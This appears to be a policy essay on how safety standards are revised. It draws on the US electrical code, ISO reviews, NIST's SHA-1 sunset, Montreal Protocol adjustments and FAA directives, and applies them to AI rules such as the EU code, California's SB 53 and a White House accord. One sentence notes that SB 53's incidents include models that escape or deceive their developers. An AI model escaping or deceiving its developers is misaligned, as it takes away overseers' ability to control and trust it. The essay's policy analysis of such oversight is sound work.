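People who want a change have to explain the problem and persuade the panel, and outsiders can succeed. Minnesota's labour department reports that it sent in around 40 proposals and that NFPA accepted many of them (Minnesota DLI, 2025). But somebody who discovered a new hazard in October 2023 had missed the deadline and could not propose a change for the next edition until the end of September 2025. NFPA can issue temporary amendments between editions, which helps with urgent problems.

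A new edition has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and the longest delays occur at this step. In October 2025, 20 states used the 2023 edition, 19 the 2020 edition, five the 2017 edition and two the 2008 edition, according to Eaton, an electrical equipment maker. Mike Holt Enterprises, a training company for electricians, lists Maine as having moved to the 2026 edition in July 2026, while Indiana has applied the 2008 edition to commercial buildings since June 2009. NFPA has published six editions since then. Its cycle includes no date on which old editions expire, so a state keeps its current edition unless it acts.

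### Reviews that keep the old text

ISO also works to a calendar, but it schedules reviews, which may not lead to a new version. The committee responsible for a standard can start a review at any time. If it has not done so after five years, ISO automatically sends a ballot to its members, according to a description of the process published by the OECD. Members report whether their country uses the standard or refers to it in regulations, and whether the text is still technically sound. They can confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

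The committee responsible for ISO 9001, the standard for managing quality in an organisation, set up a group to study a possible revision while it was reviewing the 2015 edition. *Confirm or Revise?* (2019) complained that the committee seemed unable to decide, which left certified companies, auditors and consultants unsure what to prepare for. The review ended with the 2015 text unchanged, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check* reported.

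Confirming a text is the right decision if the text is still good, but a vote to confirm looks the same whether the members examined the standard closely or preferred to avoid the work. Under CEN's *Review of European Standards*, ISO's confirmation of a standard also confirms any identical European standard, without a review by CEN.

### An expiry date for a weak algorithm

A sunset date is a date, fixed in advance, when an old version of a standard stops being acceptable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used sunset dates to retire SHA-1, a hash function in its standards since 1995.

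A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the message produces a very different string. A person signs a long document electronically by signing its string. If an attacker can make a harmless document and a harmful one with the same string, she can ask somebody to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other.

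In 2005 researchers described a way to find such pairs faster than by random trial, though nobody had yet found a pair. NIST's *Hash Functions* records the agency's next steps.

| Date | What NIST told federal agencies |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | Stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and use the newer SHA-2 functions for them after 2010 |
| September 2012 | Stop using SHA-1 to create signatures |
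| August 2015 | The same again |
| December 2022 | Move away from SHA-1 for everything as soon as possible, with a final date of 31 December 2030 |

Researchers produced the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, eleven years after NIST's original warning. NIST had therefore acted on a theoretical weakness, while people who worked on TLS tended to wait for a working attack. NIST still allowed SHA-1 for uses that don't depend on such pairs being hard to find.

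The full withdrawal of SHA-1 will still have taken almost 25 years. NIST had to repeat its instruction about signatures twice after the 2010 deadline, which suggests that the deadline alone was not enough. In its 2022 announcement, NIST gave companies eight years to submit new encryption modules for approval and warned them not to leave it late, because submissions pile up before a deadline. After 2030 the government may not buy modules that still use SHA-1, but this does not remove the algorithm from machines the government already owns. Companies with more to lose acted sooner, and SecurityWeek reports that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Mozilla had already taken steps to abandon SHA-1.

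Once NIST has announced a date for retiring a method, anyone who wants to keep using it has to argue for more time. In *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024), NIST proposed the same 2030 date for another group of hash functions and asked reviewers whether it would cause problems. With car seats, by contrast, the people who wanted a change had to keep making the case for fifty years.

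A sunset date is much easier to set when a replacement exists. NIST, for example, could tell agencies to use SHA-2 instead. If a law made a test for dangerous AI abilities expire in 2028 and nobody had invented a better one by then, officials would have to extend the date, do without a test or stop companies from releasing models.

### Tightening a treaty without ratifying it again

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Changing a treaty normally requires each country to ratify the change, which can take years. The protocol has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening the limits on chemicals it already covers.

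1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. A proposal for an adjustment goes to all members at least six months before they meet.
3. The members try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice.

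Members of the Montreal Protocol adopted one set of adjustments in London on 29 June 1990. It came into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A later set also took about eight months, from its adoption in Vienna on 7 December 1995 to its entry into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

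The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC use in richer countries by the late 1990s. The London adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 the members brought the date forward to 1996. Altogether they have adjusted the treaty in seven different years, most recently 2018. The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around the middle of the century.

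The voting rule also changed. At first, a majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users extra weight. An amendment, whose text UNEP reproduces, replaced this requirement with the separate majorities of developing and other countries. Weighting a committee's votes on AI safety by companies' market share would create the same problem, because the companies with the largest shares would have extra weight.

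Members can't use the adjustment procedure to add a new chemical, which requires an amendment that countries then ratify. They agreed in 2016 to control HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify that change until 2022. Adjustments therefore work well for changing the level of safety but can't address a risk that the first negotiators left out. Ozone regulation also had an advantage that AI regulation lacks, because governments can count the tonnes of a chemical that a country makes and imports.

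### Orders after an accident

Aviation regulators can impose new safety requirements without waiting for a revision cycle or a meeting. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, and thinks others of the same design probably have it or will develop it, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive requires a repair, an inspection or a limit on flying, and sets a deadline after which nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA usually asks for comments first, but in an emergency it can send the directive straight to operators.

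The FAA has to justify the order. An airline that prefers another repair can ask to use it, but has to show that it would be safe enough. Airlines therefore have some freedom in how they meet the required level of safety.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how fast the procedure can be and how it can fail. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a single faulty sensor could make the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down. The directive gave airlines three days to add pilot instructions to the flight manual, but it did not require changes to the software or the sensors.

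That December an internal FAA analysis, which a congressional inquiry later made public, estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had done so, and in November 2020 it issued a directive that required the new software. The first crash had prompted an FAA order within days, but that order required only the cheapest remedy and relied on pilots to handle the fault.

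### What the AI rules contain

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office must encourage the review of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge. The Act sets no interval for these reviews and doesn't make old versions of a code expire. The code does set an interval for companies' own frameworks. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, which can include serious incidents or near misses involving its own models or similar ones. Of all the AI rules, this requirement is the closest to an airworthiness directive, but the company itself decides what an incident implies for its framework.

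The yearly framework review under California's SB 53, like an ISO review, can leave the text unchanged. A developer has to publish a justification only if it makes a material change, so it must explain replacing an outdated test but not keeping one. The explanation could be short, but it would make more sense to require one in both cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

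The state has its own yearly review, but it covers only definitions, such as which models and developers count as "frontier". From 2027 California's Department of Technology will recommend updates, which will take effect only if the Legislature passes them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change these definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but lawmakers removed that power. Nobody is required to review regularly whether the ten subjects in a framework are still the right ones. The law instead relies on companies to fill in its requirements "as they establish best practices" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

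The White House accord is a single page. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Published accounts describe no procedure for changing the accord, but it has changed quickly in practice. The companies agreed on the December and January deadlines only 65 days after signing it, at a meeting with the administration's task force, which Stan reports is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Voluntary promises like these are easy to revise because nobody can be forced to accept the changes.

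| Rule | What starts a revision | Who decides | Who has to make the case | When the old version stops being acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electrical code | The calendar, every three years | NFPA, then each state | Whoever wants a change | When a state adopts a newer edition |
| ISO standard | A review at least every five years | National standards bodies | Whoever wants a change | When ISO replaces or withdraws it, if a law doesn't still cite it |
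| SHA-1 | Evidence of weakness | NIST | Whoever wants more time | End of 2030 for new federal purchases |
| Montreal Protocol limits | Expert assessments and a proposal | Member countries | Whoever proposes a cut | On a date in the adjustment |
| Airworthiness directive | An unsafe condition | FAA | The FAA, then any operator who wants another remedy | On a date in the directive |
| EU code | The AI Office's judgement | The Commission, after consultation | Not specified | No date |
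| Framework under the EU code | Twelve months, or a warning sign | The company, which the Commission can challenge | The company | When the company updates it |
| Framework under SB 53 | A yearly review | The company | The company, but only if it makes a material change | When the company changes it |
| SB 53's definitions | A yearly recommendation | The Legislature | Whoever wants a change | When a new law takes effect |
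| White House accord | A meeting, so far | The companies and the administration | Not specified | No date |

### A test that misses a dangerous ability

As a hypothetical illustration of these differences, suppose most frontier developers use the same 200 questions to check whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. On 1 March 2027, a university team shows that a model can answer the questions badly and still guide an amateur through the work if it has access to laboratory software. Nobody has been hurt when the team publishes a better test that includes the software.

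The EU code requires signatories' tests to be state of the art, so a new test could become required without anyone rewriting the code. A careful company would switch to the new test within weeks, but a reluctant one could argue that it was unproven, and the code has no fixed procedure for settling the argument. If the Commission decided to name the test in a new version of the code, and drafting took as long as it did the first time, the text would be ready in about December 2027.

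California could not require the test without a new law. Legislators might add the requirement to a bill already in progress and pass it in September, to take effect in January 2028. If they waited for the following year's session, it would take effect in January 2029. In the meantime, a developer that had finished its yearly review in February 2027 would not have to review its framework again for almost a year, and could then decide to keep the 200 questions. The Department of Technology's recommendations would not help, because they don't cover tests.

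| Procedure | Earliest date it could require the better test |
|---|---|
| Order like an emergency airworthiness directive | March 2027 |
| EU code, under its "state of the art" duty | Spring 2027, but with no deadline |
| EU code, with the test written in | About December 2027 |
| SB 53, through a bill already in progress | January 2028 |
| Vote like a Montreal adjustment, with six months' notice and eight months to take effect | May 2028 |
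| SB 53, through a bill in the next session | January 2029 |
| Cycle like the electrical code's, after missing the deadline for the 2029 edition | 2031, before any state adopts it |
| White House accord | Whenever the companies agree, or never |

The developers could all adopt the test voluntarily in April, and some probably would. The dates matter for the company that doesn't want to.

### A standing board

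*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI needs a permanent body to keep its auditing standards up to date, because a fixed standard can quickly become outdated as a product changes. In less than a year, ChatGPT switched underlying models and gained the ability to accept and create images. The risks can change even when the model doesn't. Many people assumed that a program that only produced text could not carry out a project with several steps, until programs such as AutoGPT did so in early 2023 by linking many runs of a model together. A model that is harmless today could also become dangerous when somebody releases better software for designing biological molecules.

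They want the board to look beyond the finished model to how a company collects data, trains its systems and treats staff who raise concerns. That would help in the invented case, because safety would depend less on one set of questions. They draw partly on accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that auditors apply, and stress that such standards should be more than "merely common industry practices".

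Manheim and colleagues go further and call it "actively harmful" to create AI auditing standards without such a board, because doing so produces many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. This is too strong, since an outdated rule can still force a careless company to do something, as the old exposure limits did. But the boiler code supports their main proposal, because the people who wrote it asked for a permanent committee from the start.

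A board's quick revisions have little effect if the law still cites its old standards. When a US federal agency makes a private standard binding, it has to name a particular edition, and later editions aren't binding until the agency acts again. This is how an exposure list from 1968 could remain in force after its own authors had corrected it. A law could instead refer to the board's current standard, but then a private body could change companies' legal duties by itself. If the companies controlled the board, they could vote to relax their own obligations.

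As a compromise, each update could take effect automatically unless a public agency rejected it within a set time, so that inaction would favour the newer standard. If the board had 60 days to examine the new, better virus test, the agency had 60 to review it and companies had 60 to prepare, the test would become compulsory at the end of August 2027.

The closest thing to such a board is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no public supervisor. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Even with his permission, someone in government would still need the power to reject a weak update and to demand one that the board had failed to make.

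### Incident reports as a trigger

California already collects reports of critical safety incidents. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized summary every year, but nothing requires the state to change its rules in response. In their report on the law, Singer, Ziosi and others argue that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to sort it.

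Aviation's trigger works partly because aircraft of the same type share a design, so a fault in one is evidence about the rest. Frontier models from different companies share less of their design, but the companies may use the same test for dangerous abilities. A trigger for AI could therefore apply to the test. If someone credibly showed that the test had missed a dangerous ability, every company relying on it would have 30 days to switch to a better test or show by other means that its models lacked that ability.

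This would also catch problems before anyone was hurt. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers actual harm, stolen models and models that escape or deceive their developers, so nobody would have to report a flaw that a university team found in a test. In the hypothetical case, an incident trigger alone would have no effect until an amateur had made the virus.

An independent reviewer would need to check the claims, since a company could otherwise force a competitor to redo its tests by publishing a dubious result. A developer might also respond to a failed test only by adding a sentence to its usage policy, much as the first 737 MAX directive added a page to the flight manual. A rule should therefore require evidence that the remedy works.

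### The price of frequent revision

Every change to a standard takes money and attention. Members of Minnesota's electrical committee went through the changes in the 2026 code page by page and marked those that needed a cost analysis (Minnesota DLI, 2026). The next edition will grow from nine chapters to 23, so electricians will have to learn where to find rules they already know.

Frequent changes can also make a standard less effective. If auditors need four months to master a new test and the test changes every six months, they are fully competent only a third of the time. A company that expects another change soon may delay improvements until it knows what the next version will require.

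A revision can also make a standard worse. Each one reopens debate about what the standard should say, and the people with the most at stake will take part. When ISO reviewed its guidance on social responsibility, the IOE, which represents employers, issued a joint statement with an international trade union body for use in lobbying national standards bodies. Both were entitled to do so, but small charities would struggle to follow every review.

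Legislators can limit this risk by making it harder to weaken a rule than to strengthen it. The US law on appliance energy efficiency, for example, forbids the government to replace a standard with a less demanding one. A complete ban would be dangerous for AI tests, because some will turn out to be useless or misleading and should be dropped. It would also make officials more cautious about setting strict requirements in the first place. Such protection makes more sense for the level of safety than for individual tests. A board could replace a test whenever it liked if it showed that the new one detected the danger at least as well, but any proposal to accept more risk would need a larger majority and published evidence.
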